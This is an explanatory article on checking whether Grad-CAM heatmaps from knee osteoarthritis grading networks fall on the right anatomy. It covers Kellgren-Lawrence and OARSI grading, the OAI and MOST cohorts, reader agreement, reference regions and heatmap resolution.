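# Checking AI heatmaps against anatomy in knee osteoarthritis grading

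## Knee X-rays, Kellgren-Lawrence grades and heatmaps

Osteoarthritis of the knee is a disease of the whole joint, in which the cartilage wears away and the bone beneath and around it changes. It causes pain and stiffness, and at an advanced stage surgeons may replace the joint. Doctors usually judge its severity from an ordinary X-ray and most often report it as a Kellgren-Lawrence (KL) grade, a single score for the whole knee X-ray from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, reported that some insurers wanted to see the grade before approving a knee replacement.

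Researchers have trained neural networks to assign Kellgren-Lawrence grades to knee X-rays, and many also publish a heatmap showing how much each area of the X-ray contributed to the model's output. The grade seems easier to trust if the bright part of the heatmap lies where a radiologist would look. Checking whether that trust is justified starts with the anatomy of the knee.

### What a standing knee X-ray shows

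The usual knee X-ray is a front view, taken with the patient standing, often with the knees slightly bent. The beam crosses the joint from front to back or from back to front. The thigh bone (femur) is at the top and ends in two rounded knobs. The shin bone (tibia) is below it and ends in a nearly flat surface with two small peaks in the middle, the tibial spines. A dark gap separates the two bones. The midline divides the joint into an inner (medial) and an outer (lateral) compartment, which can be told apart because the thin second bone of the lower leg lies on the outer side. The kneecap appears as a faint disc over the end of the thigh bone, and the joint between them is hardly visible from this angle.

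Cartilage and meniscus fill the gap between the bones, but neither stops enough of the X-ray beam to show up. Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* that a reader therefore has to estimate cartilage loss indirectly, from the width of the gap and changes in the bone, using a flat image of a three-dimensional joint.

Joint-space narrowing is the loss of the visible gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone. It often affects one compartment more than the other, and in the worst knees the two bones appear to touch. An osteophyte is a bony outgrowth at the edge of a joint. On a front view it looks like a small lip or spur at the corner of the thigh bone or shin bone, though some osteophytes sit on the tibial spines. Sclerosis is a hardening of the bone under the cartilage and appears as a whiter band along the joint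 surface. Deformity means that the bone ends have lost their normal outline, as when a rounded knuckle has flattened or the edge of the shin bone has become square. *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) lists all of these as evidence of osteoarthritis, along with small cyst-like areas in the bone with hardened walls.

The signs differ in size and location. An osteophyte may cover a few square millimetres at one corner of the joint, while narrowing, which is a loss of space between the bones, can extend across a whole compartment.

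### The five grades

The criteria below follow the wording that Radiopaedia's *Kellgren and Lawrence system for classification of osteoarthritis* gives as the original description.

| KL grade | Joint space | Osteophytes | Other bone changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | No change | None | None |
| 1 (doubtful) | Doubtful narrowing | Possible lipping | Not mentioned |
| 2 (minimal) | Possible narrowing | Definite | Not mentioned |
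| 3 (moderate) | Definite narrowing | Moderate, multiple | Some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 (severe) | Marked narrowing | Large | Severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends |

The term "original" needs qualifying because, according to Kohn and colleagues, the 1957 paper named the five grades and listed the signs but never said which signs belonged to which grade. Other versions of the criteria are also in circulation, which matters for anyone using the grade as a reference.

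By convention, osteoarthritis counts as present from grade 2 upwards. Under this wording, a definite osteophyte raises a knee from grade 1 to grade 2, and joint space narrowing is required only from grade 3. The grade does not record where the signs are, so two knees can both be grade 3 even if one has a narrowed inner compartment and the other a narrowed outer one.

### From an X-ray to five probabilities

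A convolutional network is a long calculation on the brightness values of an image, with internal numbers (weights) that come from training examples and not from a programmer. The network of Tiulpin and colleagues is a fairly simple case. Their software first finds the joint and crops the X-ray to a square 130 millimetres wide. From this it cuts two patches, one for each side of the joint, and mirrors the inner one so that both face the same way. Small grids of weights, three pixels by three, then slide over each patch and produce a high value wherever the local pattern resembles the pattern in the grid. Further layers repeat the operation on the results of the previous one, so that simple edges combine into larger shapes. The network averages the final values over each patch, joins the two sets of averages and computes from them one score per grade, z₀ to z₄. A last step, the softmax, turns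 the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(grade j) = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)]

For example, if grades 0 to 4 had invented scores of 0.1, 0.9, 2.0, 0.6 and −1.5, the probability would be 57 per cent for grade 2, 19 per cent for grade 1 and 14 per cent for grade 3. The model's output would be grade 2.

During training, a program compares these probabilities with the grade that human readers gave the knee, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that grade more probable. Tiulpin and colleagues did this with 18,376 knee images. The grade is the only label, with no separate information about osteophytes or joint space, so the program can learn any pattern in the image that helps predict the grade.

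These networks are useful but often assign the wrong grade. On 5,960 knees from a different study, Tiulpin and colleagues' network was about 67 per cent accurate, averaged over the grades. *KneeXNeT* (Srikijkasemwat, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) combined ten networks and got 72 per cent of grades right. Grade 1 is the hardest to recognise. In *Anatomically-Focused Patches for Lightweight and Explainable Knee OA Grading*, Chang and Lombaert built a network from small patches along the joint line. It recognised 44 per cent of the grade 1 knees and assigned another 34 per cent to grade 0. Many of the heatmaps a checker sees will therefore be for a wrong grade, usually a neighbouring one.

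### What a heatmap is

A heatmap assigns a number to every area of the X-ray, and software usually paints these numbers over the image in colour, with red for the highest. Papers also call it a saliency map, an attribution map or, as Tiulpin and colleagues do, an attention map. Methods compute the numbers differently and can produce different heatmaps for the same knee and the same network. Most methods compute a heatmap for one output of the network, so the heatmaps for grade 2 and grade 3 can differ, and a checker has to know which one is on the screen. A heatmap also marks a location without identifying the feature there. Red at the inner edge of the joint may relate to an osteophyte, the narrow end of the gap or the whiter bone just below it.

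### The two cohorts behind most of the research

Most networks for grading knee osteoarthritis are trained on X-rays from one or both of two American studies that followed thousands of people for years and made the images available to other researchers.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, 58 per cent of them women, at four clinical centres between February 2004 and May 2006. GHDx's data catalogue entry, *United States Osteoarthritis Initiative, A Knee Health Study*, records that participants either had knee osteoarthritis with symptoms or were at risk of it. *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, the project page of the US federal research institute NIAMS, lists clinic visits with imaging at the start and after 12, 24, 36, 48, 72 and 96 months. Severe disease is rare in the data. Of the 8,952 knees that Chang and Lombaert took from the first visit, 3,447 had grade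 0 and only 295 had grade 4, so any conclusion about heatmaps for grade 4 will rest on few knees.

Staff at Boston University graded the OAI images centrally. *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, which used the grades for another purpose, describes the procedure. Patients stood while a frame held their knees in a fixed position. When readers disagreed about whether osteoarthritis was present, a panel of three decided by majority. The clinical centres had made their own readings at enrolment, and these can differ from the central ones, so it matters which set a network was trained on.

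The Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST) began with 3,026 people and later recruited 1,525 more. It sought out people with knee symptoms, so osteoarthritis is more common among its participants than in the general population. According to the MOST reading protocol of March 2023, two expert readers, also at Boston University, scored each person's X-rays. They had no access to the clinical data, but they viewed the images from different visits side by side and knew their order. If they disagreed about whether osteoarthritis was present or had progressed, they met with a third reader and agreed on a score.

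Smaller disagreements did not go to such a meeting. When one reader gave a knee grade 2 at two successive visits and the other gave it grade 3 at both, the data file kept the senior reader's score. A MOST grade can therefore be one expert's reading that a colleague disagreed with. The same is true of osteophytes and sclerosis, which the readers scored separately but did not adjudicate.

The separate scores for joint space narrowing and osteophytes are still useful for checking heatmaps because they show where each sign is, which the KL grade does not. Both cohorts supply them as OARSI grades, which run from 0 to 3 at named sites of the knee and come from the atlas of the Osteoarthritis Research Society International. MOST also uses a KL value of 1.9 for knees with definite osteophytes but no narrowing on the front view. Its summary variable counts these knees as free of osteoarthritis up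 to the seven-year visit and as affected at later visits. Developers who round 1.9 up to 2 therefore train their networks on a different task from those who group these knees with the healthy ones.

### Three questions about one heatmap

The passage on heatmaps in *KneeXNeT* is typical of the literature. Srikijkasemwat and colleagues observed that the bright area lay between the bones, took this as a possible sign of joint-space narrowing, and concluded that the heatmap shows how the model relies on clinically relevant features. Their model may rely on such features, but the conclusion contains three claims, and the observation directly supports only one.

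The supported claim is that the heatmap falls on the right anatomy. Anyone can test this without the network, using the X-ray, the heatmap and a reference region, which is the part of the X-ray that the checker has decided the heatmap should highlight.

Researchers call a heatmap faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on. An unfaithful heatmap can still fall on the joint and look right to an expert, because the joint is in the middle of nearly every cropped image. Inspecting a heatmap therefore can't establish that it is faithful. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering the highlighted area and seeing whether the grade changes.

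Even a faithful heatmap that falls on the joint doesn't show whether the model used that area for a medically sound reason. For example, a narrow joint space is a sign of osteoarthritis because it reflects lost cartilage and meniscus, but its apparent width also depends on how the X-ray beam passes through the joint. The MOST protocol mentions knees whose joint space seemed to improve between visits, and suggests a change of beam angle as an explanation. A network that measures the joint space without allowing for the angle would produce a faithful heatmap in the right place, but it would still grade some knees too high because of how a technician set up the machine.

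A heatmap can also be faithful to the model but fail the anatomy check, for example by highlighting a letter that marks the side of the body. That failure is useful to the developer because it shows that the model relies on the letter.

### Why anyone checks

When Tiulpin and colleagues added heatmaps to their system, they were concerned that a network with many weights and only thousands of training images might react to background noise or image artefacts instead of the disease. They also note that X-rays differ between hospitals because of equipment and settings, even when the knees are alike. A shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, can therefore raise the score on test images from the same source and be useless on images from elsewhere.

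Tiulpin and colleagues trained their network on one cohort, MOST, and reported its results on another, OAI. This is a better test than pooling the cohorts and splitting the pool, but it is still a fairly easy one because the cohorts are similar. Both studies positioned standing patients to a fixed protocol and sent their images to Boston University for grading. An ordinary clinic does neither, so a network could rely on a pattern that works in both cohorts but fails in a clinic. A heatmap might reveal this beforehand, provided that it accurately shows what the network relies on and the checker knows which areas it should highlight.

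## Deciding where the heatmap should point

A KL grade does not record where the signs are, so knees with the same grade can differ widely. Grade 3, in its original wording, requires definite joint-space narrowing and multiple osteophytes. The narrowing can affect the medial compartment, the lateral compartment or both. The osteophytes can sit at any two or more of the joint's four outer corners, which are the medial and lateral edges of the thigh bone and shin bone. With 3 possibilities for the narrowing and 11 for the osteophytes, 33 different patterns fit grade 3. A heatmap that is brightest over the lateral compartment would be right for some of these knees and wrong for others, so the grade alone does not determine a reference region.

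### What the grade mixes together

The grade also combines osteophytes and joint space narrowing, which can develop separately. In *Relationship between radiographic changes and symptoms or physical examination findings*, a three-year study of people with painful medial compartment osteoarthritis, the osteophyte score rose in half of the knees whose joint space had not narrowed further.

In MOST (2023), 321 of the left knees X-rayed at the 144-month visit had grade 2 with some joint-space narrowing, and another 129 were coded 1.9, which means definite osteophytes without narrowing. A developer who rounds 1.9 up to 2 would treat all 450 as grade 2, and in 29 per cent of them a heatmap centred on the joint space would miss the osteophytes on which the grade was based.

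A knee can also have narrowing without an osteophyte. The original criteria have no suitable grade for such a knee, since grade 2 requires a definite osteophyte. The MOST protocol has a category for knees with a KL grade of 0 or 1 and a narrowing score above 0, and a checker who went by the KL grade would expect no lesion in these knees. Knees with narrowing alone may be rare. Schiphof's *Identifying Knee Osteoarthritis* describes a 1995 study in which a radiologist read 50 X-rays on a modified scale that allowed grade 2 for narrowing alone and never used that option, though 50 X-rays are too few to establish how common the pattern is.

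The definitions of the mild grades are vague. A reader who assigns grade 1 is unsure whether an osteophyte or joint space narrowing is present, and a checker can be no surer when drawing a region around either. Grade 2 requires a definite osteophyte but only "possible" narrowing, so it is unclear whether the reference region should include the joint space. In *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee*, Olsson, Akbarian and colleagues (2021) cite the vague definitions of the middle grades to explain their network's errors. The network recognised grade 2 less reliably than any other grade.

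Nor do all readers work from the same text. Schiphof compared 18 cohort studies that professed to use the original criteria and found five versions. Three of them would lead to different reference regions:

| Cohorts | KL 1 | KL 2 | KL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, Southeast Michigan (original wording) | Doubtful narrowing, possible lipping | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing | Moderate multiple osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity |
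| Johnston County, most Chingford papers | Minute osteophyte of doubtful significance | Definite osteophyte, normal joint space | Moderate narrowing, with osteophytes |
| Beijing | Possible osteophytes only | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing | Moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing, or both |

A heatmap that highlights the joint space of a grade 2 knee is in the wrong place under the Johnston County wording. Under the Beijing wording, a grade 3 knee may have narrowing without moderate osteophytes, or moderate osteophytes without narrowing.

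Different versions of the grade definitions are still in use. In January 2026, *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* defined grade 1 as doubtful narrowing with possible lipping, while *Association between knee osteoarthritis and volumetric bone mineral density* defined it as possible osteophytes only. The Chinese cohort study *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* used the Beijing wording. Boston University had trained its readers, and OAI images served as the standard. Staff at the same university graded the OAI and MOST images, so a checker should look up which wording they followed rather than assume it was the original.

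### How far readers agree on the grade

Even when they share a text, two readers will give some knees different grades. Researchers usually express agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of knees on which the readers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned their usual mix of grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

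On a scale with five grades, a disagreement between 1 and 2 matters less than one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of knees that one reader graded i and the other graded j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of grades. Chang and Lombaert use quadratic weights, (i − j)², so the penalty is 1 for neighbouring grades and 16 when one reader gives grade 0 and the other grade 4. Linear weights give a different kappa for the same readings, so a checker should compare only kappas that use the same weights. Schiphof calls kappas from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, from 0.6 to 0.8 good and above 0.8 very good.

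Schiphof and colleagues tested agreement in the Rotterdam Study, a cohort from the general population. Two trained readers both graded 659 knees with the original wording and reached a weighted kappa of 0.41. They were least consistent about whether a knee had any sign at all, which determines whether a heatmap has a lesion to point at. They agreed on whether the grade was 0 or higher for 76 per cent of knees, but the reported kappa of 0.32 implies that chance alone would have produced about 65 per cent agreement. They agreed on whether the grade was 0–1 or 2–4 for 95 per cent of knees, against about 87 per cent by chance, and kappa was 0.62.

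The figure is low partly because 81 per cent of the Rotterdam knees were grade 0, and chance agreement is high when most knees fall into one grade. The wording of the criteria also mattered. When the two readers regraded subsets of the same knees using other versions of the criteria, their weighted kappa was 0.63 when grade 1 meant "possible osteophytes only" and 0.35 when it meant "possible osteophytic lipping". With the lipping definition, they put almost half of the knees at grade 1 or higher, compared with 18 per cent under the original criteria.

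Training can raise agreement considerably. The readers trained in Boston for *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reached a weighted kappa of 0.82. Each batch of 100 X-rays they read included 10 from the OAI as a test.

Software can also raise agreement between readers, but in a way that makes their grades less useful as a reference. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a study in which 11 readers graded 225 X-rays with and without a commercial program. Agreement rose from moderate to strong when they used it. However, the program had already filled in the grading form, so the easiest choice was to accept its answer. RSNA links about a third of the inaccurate grades to a wrong suggestion. Checking a network against such grades partly means comparing it with another network. The study's own reference,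 a majority vote of three specialist radiologists, avoids this problem.

### Six grades instead of one

The OARSI grades score each sign at its own site, and six of them are useful for checking heatmaps. Four are for osteophytes, one at each outer corner of the joint, and two are for narrowing, one in each compartment. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin and Saarakkala, 2020) reports complete sets of these grades for 19,704 knee images in the OAI and 11,743 in MOST, so anyone checking heatmaps on either cohort does not need to commission new readings.

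The two systems can disagree about which knees have osteoarthritis. In *Defining the presence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (Culvenor and colleagues, 2015), one physician graded 1,178 knees with both. By the usual KL threshold of grade 2, 167 knees (14.2 per cent) had osteoarthritis, compared with 309 (26.2 per cent) by the OARSI criteria. A knee met the OARSI criteria if it had a narrowing grade of at least 2, osteophyte grades adding up to at least 2, or grade 1 for both signs.

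At least 142 knees therefore had signs at named sites even though the KL threshold classed them as free of the disease. A heatmap that correctly marked those signs would count as a mistake in a check based on that threshold. One person made all the readings, so differences between readers cannot explain the gap.

OARSI grades are still a reader's judgement, as Tiulpin and Saarakkala acknowledge, and MOST did not resolve its readers' disagreements about osteophytes. The six grades also leave out sclerosis (whitened bone under the joint gap) and attrition (loss of bone at the joint surface). The atlas covers both at certain sites, but Tiulpin and Saarakkala had too little data to use them. A heatmap that is bright on whitened bone may therefore mark a real sign that the reference leaves out.

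Before using the grades, a checker has to look at how the data file records them:

- MOST includes narrowing grades such as 2.4. At a follow-up visit, the fraction means that the gap has narrowed since an earlier visit but is still within grade 2. MOST warns against treating it as an amount, and for a reference region the checker can drop it.
- Some studies report only a total. The Finnish surgical trial *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear* added the osteophyte and narrowing grades into one score from 0 to 18, which loses the location again.
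- Some grades come from a program. *Influence of major trauma and lower limb loss on radiographic progression* took both its KL grades and its OARSI narrowing grades from semi-automated software that was 82 per cent accurate for KL.

Where no OARSI grades exist, recording the affected side of the joint is an easy substitute. Olsson and colleagues, who worked with ordinary hospital X-rays, added separate labels for medial and lateral osteoarthritis to the KL grade. With such a label, the reference region is half the joint, which is coarse but can show that a heatmap is on the wrong side.

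### From a site to a region

An OARSI grade refers to a site, such as the medial edge of the shin bone, but the checker still has to decide which pixels belong to that site.

**Bone landmarks.** Software can place the sites automatically. Chang and Lombaert used BoneFinder, a program that marks 74 points along the outlines of the thigh bone and shin bone. They kept the 41 points on the joint surfaces and cut a 10 by 10 millimetre square around each as input for their network. A checker can use such points to build reference regions, with a square at each outer corner and a band along each compartment. These regions are the same physical size in every knee. They exist in healthy knees too, so the checker must use the OARSI grades to choose which ones count for a given knee.

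These regions are large compared with a typical osteophyte. In *Serum hyaluronic acid concentration predicts the progression of joint space narrowing*, software measured a mean osteophyte area of 12 square millimetres in grade 3 knees, about an eighth of a 10-millimetre square. Landmark errors also shift the regions, and Chang and Lombaert say that their method depends on detecting the bone outline accurately.

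Checking whether the heatmap falls on the joint line would also not test their own network. Their software builds the heatmap from the patches and leaves the rest of the image empty, so the heatmap must fall on the joint line.

**Segmented joint space.** For narrowing, a second network can trace the gap itself by labelling each pixel as medial joint space, lateral joint space or background. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Knee-xRAI*, trained one on contours from orthopaedic specialists. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the specialists' contours, it scored 0.89. Their software then takes 16 evenly spaced points along the thigh bone in each compartment, measures the distance from each to the shin bone and keeps the smallest. The result is the minimum joint-space width:

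minimum width = min d(fᵢ, tᵢ), for i = 1 to 16

where fᵢ is a point on the thigh bone, tᵢ is the matching point on the shin bone and d is the distance between them. The image files contained no pixel size, so Irfan and colleagues could report widths only in pixels.

Measuring joint space width in millimetres avoids terms like "doubtful" and "possible", but no single width separates healthy knees from diseased ones. *Serum hyaluronic acid concentration predicts the progression of joint space narrowing* reports mean widths of 3.9, 3.5, 3.2, 2.5 and 0.2 millimetres for grades 0 to 4. The standard deviation was 0.6 millimetres at grade 0 and 1.2 at grade 3. A width of 3.3 millimetres is typical of grade 2 but also within one standard deviation of the mean for grade 0.

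The segmented gap is more awkward as a reference region because it shrinks as the disease gets worse. The mean gap at grade 4 was 0.2 millimetres, although this comes from only two participants. Tiulpin and Saarakkala gave their network images with pixels 0.45 millimetres wide, so a 0.2-millimetre gap would be thinner than one pixel. The knee with the worst narrowing would have almost no region for the heatmap to hit. A band of fixed height that follows the joint line and includes both bone surfaces avoids this problem.

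A radiologist can trace the shape of a lesion by hand, including signs that the six OARSI grades don't cover, such as sclerosis or an osteophyte on the tibial spines. This takes time, and two people will draw different outlines. Irfan and colleagues had two specialists review contours and grades for 400 to 500 images but lacked the resources to measure how well the two agreed. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether a heatmap that doesn't match an outline missed the lesion or only differs from one person's drawing of it.

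Small differences between outlines matter most for small lesions. If two people each draw a 5-millimetre square and one square is offset by 1 millimetre in both directions, the squares share 64 per cent of their area. For 30-millimetre squares, the figure is 93 per cent. A checker who commissions outlines should therefore have two people independently outline a sample without seeing the heatmaps, and report how closely their outlines agree. A reader can't reasonably expect a heatmap to match the first person's outline better than the second person's outline does.

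### A grade 3 knee, site by site

Suppose a knee has KL grade 3, with narrowing in the medial compartment and one osteophyte on the medial edge of the shin bone. The original wording requires multiple osteophytes, so this knee fits the Beijing version better. This is another reason to work from the OARSI grades.

The checker first determines which side of the image is medial. Developers often mirror images so that all knees face the same way, and Chang and Lombaert flipped every left knee. If the crop includes the thin bone on the outer side of the lower leg, the medial side is the one opposite that bone.

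The next step is to set a threshold grade. Tiulpin and Saarakkala note that OARSI grade 1 already indicates an osteophyte, so the reference here includes every site graded 1 or higher. The grades and dimensions in the table are invented for the example.

| Site | OARSI grade | Reference region |
|---|---|---|
| Medial joint space | 2 | Band along the joint line, 30 mm long and 10 mm high |
| Lateral joint space | 0 | None |
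| Medial edge of shin bone | 2 | 10 mm square on the corner landmark |
| Lateral edge of shin bone | 0 | None |
| Medial edge of thigh bone | 0 | None |
| Lateral edge of thigh bone | 0 | None |

On a crop of 140 by 140 millimetres, the size that Tiulpin and Saarakkala used, the two regions cover about 2 per cent of the image. Both compartments and all four corners would cover about 5 per cent. The smaller reference is a stricter test because a heatmap spread evenly along the joint would satisfy only the larger one. The band and the square meet at the medial edge of the joint. If the heatmap is too coarse to separate them, the checker should merge them and claim only that the heatmap is on the correct side.

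Brightness over the healthy lateral compartment is harder to judge, because a network may reasonably compare the narrow side with the normal one. Irfan and colleagues trained one classifier only on measurements, and the difference in width between the two compartments was one of its two most influential inputs. The checker should therefore count brightness over the healthy compartment separately from brightness outside the joint, which has no such explanation.

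The checker has to write all of this down before anyone looks at the heatmap. In Chang and Lombaert's grade 1 example, the OARSI grades listed only medial narrowing, but the heatmap also highlighted one of the tibial spines. They explained this with earlier research that associates sharpened spines with osteoarthritis. They may be right. Kellgren and Lawrence themselves listed osteophytes on the spines in 1957, although Schiphof found little evidence that these matter. But if checkers can add regions to the reference to match the heatmap, the heatmap can never fail the check. A checker who thinks the spines are relevant should include them from the start, for every knee.

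### Knees with nothing to point at

A knee without osteoarthritis would have "none" in every row of that table, leaving no region to compare with the heatmap. Grade 0 knees alone made up well over a third of the OAI images that Chang and Lombaert used.

The network's output for such a knee still depends on something in the image. If the network works as a radiologist would hope, the evidence is spread over the whole joint, with a gap of normal width on both sides and no spur at any of the four corners. Chang and Lombaert's grade 0 heatmap was bright over the joint space and the tibial spines, and they interpreted this as a comprehensive check of all the key regions. But a network that merely responds to the middle of the image could produce much the same heatmap. The older network they used for comparison gave a broad, symmetrical heatmap for the same knee, which could equally be described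 as a comprehensive check.

The simplest solution is to leave these knees out of the comparison with lesion sites and report how many were excluded. The checker should identify them by OARSI grades of 0 at all six sites, because a KL grade of 0 or 1 does not rule out narrowing. A separate comparison can use the whole joint line as the reference region. This tests only whether the heatmap is on the joint, and averaging its results with the lesion results would make the lesion results look better than they are.

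Healthy knees are more informative when the network grades them incorrectly. If it assigns grade 2 to a knee without lesions, the heatmap for grade 2 may show which part of the image led to that grade. In an example from Olsson and colleagues, the correct grade was 0, but their network suggested 1 to 2 and the heatmap centred on a metal implant. They suspected that the network was reacting to traces of surgically treated medial osteoarthritis, but the heatmap would look the same if the network had learned to associate implants with diseased knees.

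Grade 1 knees need a separate rule because readers disagree about them most. If at least one of the six sites has an OARSI grade of 1 or more, the checker can build a reference region from it. If none does, the knee should be grouped with the healthy knees. Results for grade 1 should be reported separately from those for grades 2 to 4, where the reference is more reliable.

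## Producing the heatmap

After recording the reference region, the checker needs a heatmap to compare with it. The most common way to make one in this field is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Teoh, Othmani and colleagues (2023) found in 20 of the 61 studies they reviewed in *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence*. The choice of method and the Grad-CAM settings both affect the heatmap.

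### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of the network. This layer responds to the most complex patterns, and its output still records where in the image each one occurred. For one X-ray and a chosen grade c, the calculation has six steps:

1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and stores the output of the last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map belongs to one learned pattern, or channel, and holds high values where that pattern appears.
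2. For every value in every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, which is the rate at which the score of grade c would change if that value rose slightly. It uses the score z_c, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.
3. It averages the gradients over all positions in a feature map. The average is the channel's weight, which is positive if the pattern raises the score and negative if it lowers it.
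4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, position by position, into a single grid.
5. It sets every negative value in the grid to zero.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid values with a gradual transition.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(i)

heatmap(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

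Here Aₖ(i) is the value of feature map k at position i, N is the number of positions and αₖ is the weight of channel k.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify step 5 by saying that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the dog's pixels count against "cat". In a knee X-ray, however, the other categories are other grades of the same joint. A negative value in the heatmap for grade 4 may come from a lateral joint space of normal width, which is good evidence against grade 4. A checker should therefore save the grid from step 4 as well as the clipped version.

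### Why the heatmap adds up to the score

Many networks end in a simple way. They average each feature map over all positions (average pooling), multiply each average by a fixed weight and add a constant, the bias. Tiulpin and Saarakkala's networks have this design, with a separate final layer for the KL grade and for each of the six OARSI grades. The score of grade c is then:

z_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

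where wₖ is the final layer's weight for channel k and grade c, and b_c is the bias. Raising any single value Aₖ(i) by one unit raises the score by wₖ/N, whatever the position. Every gradient in a feature map is therefore the same, and αₖ = wₖ/N. Adding up the unclipped heatmap over all positions gives:

Σᵢ Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) = z_c − b_c

An invented network with four positions and two channels shows the arithmetic. The channel weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is 0.5.

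| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Unclipped heatmap | Clipped heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both channels average 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The unclipped heatmap sums to 1.0, which is the score minus the bias. The clipped heatmap sums to more because it omits the evidence against the grade.

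*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) derived this result for class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. The older method's heatmap uses wₖ where Grad-CAM uses wₖ/N, so its sum is N times larger. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) confirmed on eight chest X-rays that the two methods give the same heatmap apart from this factor and the clipping.

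Because of this identity, a network that gives grade 3 a high score must also produce an unclipped grade 3 heatmap with a high total, even if the grade is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues call such a heatmap a "spatial rearrangement" of evidence that the score already summarises, so a checker would be wrong to count a high score and a bright heatmap as two separate reasons to believe the grade.

However, the total does not determine where the bright areas lie. The same score could come from the medial edge of the joint or from a letter in the corner of the image, so comparing the heatmap with a reference region can still add information.

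The identity does not hold for every knee network. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* (Raza, Abbas and Hanif, 2026) describes a network that passes the feature maps through several further stages, including one that takes the maximum of each map instead of its average. Grad-CAM can still run on this network, but the averaged gradients only give a linear approximation of the later stages, so the heatmap may not add up to the score.

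Tiulpin and Saarakkala's system averages the predictions of ten trained networks, and the identity applies to each network separately. A checker therefore has to decide whether to show one network's heatmap or an average of all ten, and should report which one they used.

### How small a sign the heatmap can resolve

Raza and colleagues resize each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and their last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 7 by 7 values. Each value therefore stands for a cell 224 / 7 = 32 pixels wide. If the image spans 140 millimetres, the width of Tiulpin and Saarakkala's crops, each cell covers 140 / 7 = 20 millimetres of the knee.

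The signs of osteoarthritis are much smaller than a 20-millimetre heatmap cell. Beattie, Duryea and colleagues (2008), in *Minimum joint space width and tibial cartilage morphology in the knees*, X-rayed 119 healthy volunteers standing with slightly bent knees. The medial joint space averaged 4.8 millimetres at its narrowest point in women and 5.7 millimetres in men, about a quarter of the height of a cell. The steps between narrowing grades are smaller still. *Use of dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry to evaluate variation in bone shape*, which graded knees on low-dose bone scans, set the boundaries between its narrowing grades at 3, 2.5 and 2 millimetres. A heatmap with 20-millimetre cells can't show that the network responded to a half-millimetre difference.

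Osteophytes are also small. On the MRI scale in Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2018), *MRI-detected osteophytes of the knee*, a grade 1 osteophyte is less than 3 millimetres high and a grade 3 osteophyte is more than 5. *Medial meniscus extrusion is invariably observed and consistent with tibial osteophyte width* reports that, on MRI scans of 1,191 older people, osteophytes on the medial edge of the shin bone averaged 3.3 millimetres wide. Only 1.8 millimetres of that was bone, and the rest was cartilage, which an X-ray does not show. A spur 3 millimetres high and 3 millimetres wide would fill about 2 per cent of a cell.

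One cell at the medial edge of the joint can therefore contain the corner of the thigh bone, the end of the joint space and the corner of the shin bone. At this resolution, the checker has to merge the reference regions for these sites into a single region on each side of the joint.

Enlarging the heatmap from 49 values to 50,176 coloured pixels gives it smooth contours that hide how coarse it is, but adds no information. Bilinear interpolation cannot create a peak between grid values, so the brightest point always falls at one of the 49 original positions. That point may be 10 millimetres from the sign that caused it, even if the calculation is correct.

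A cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so after dozens of layers most of the image can influence one cell of a ResNet50. The heatmap shows the evidence's position in the feature maps, which is usually close to its position in the X-ray but may differ.

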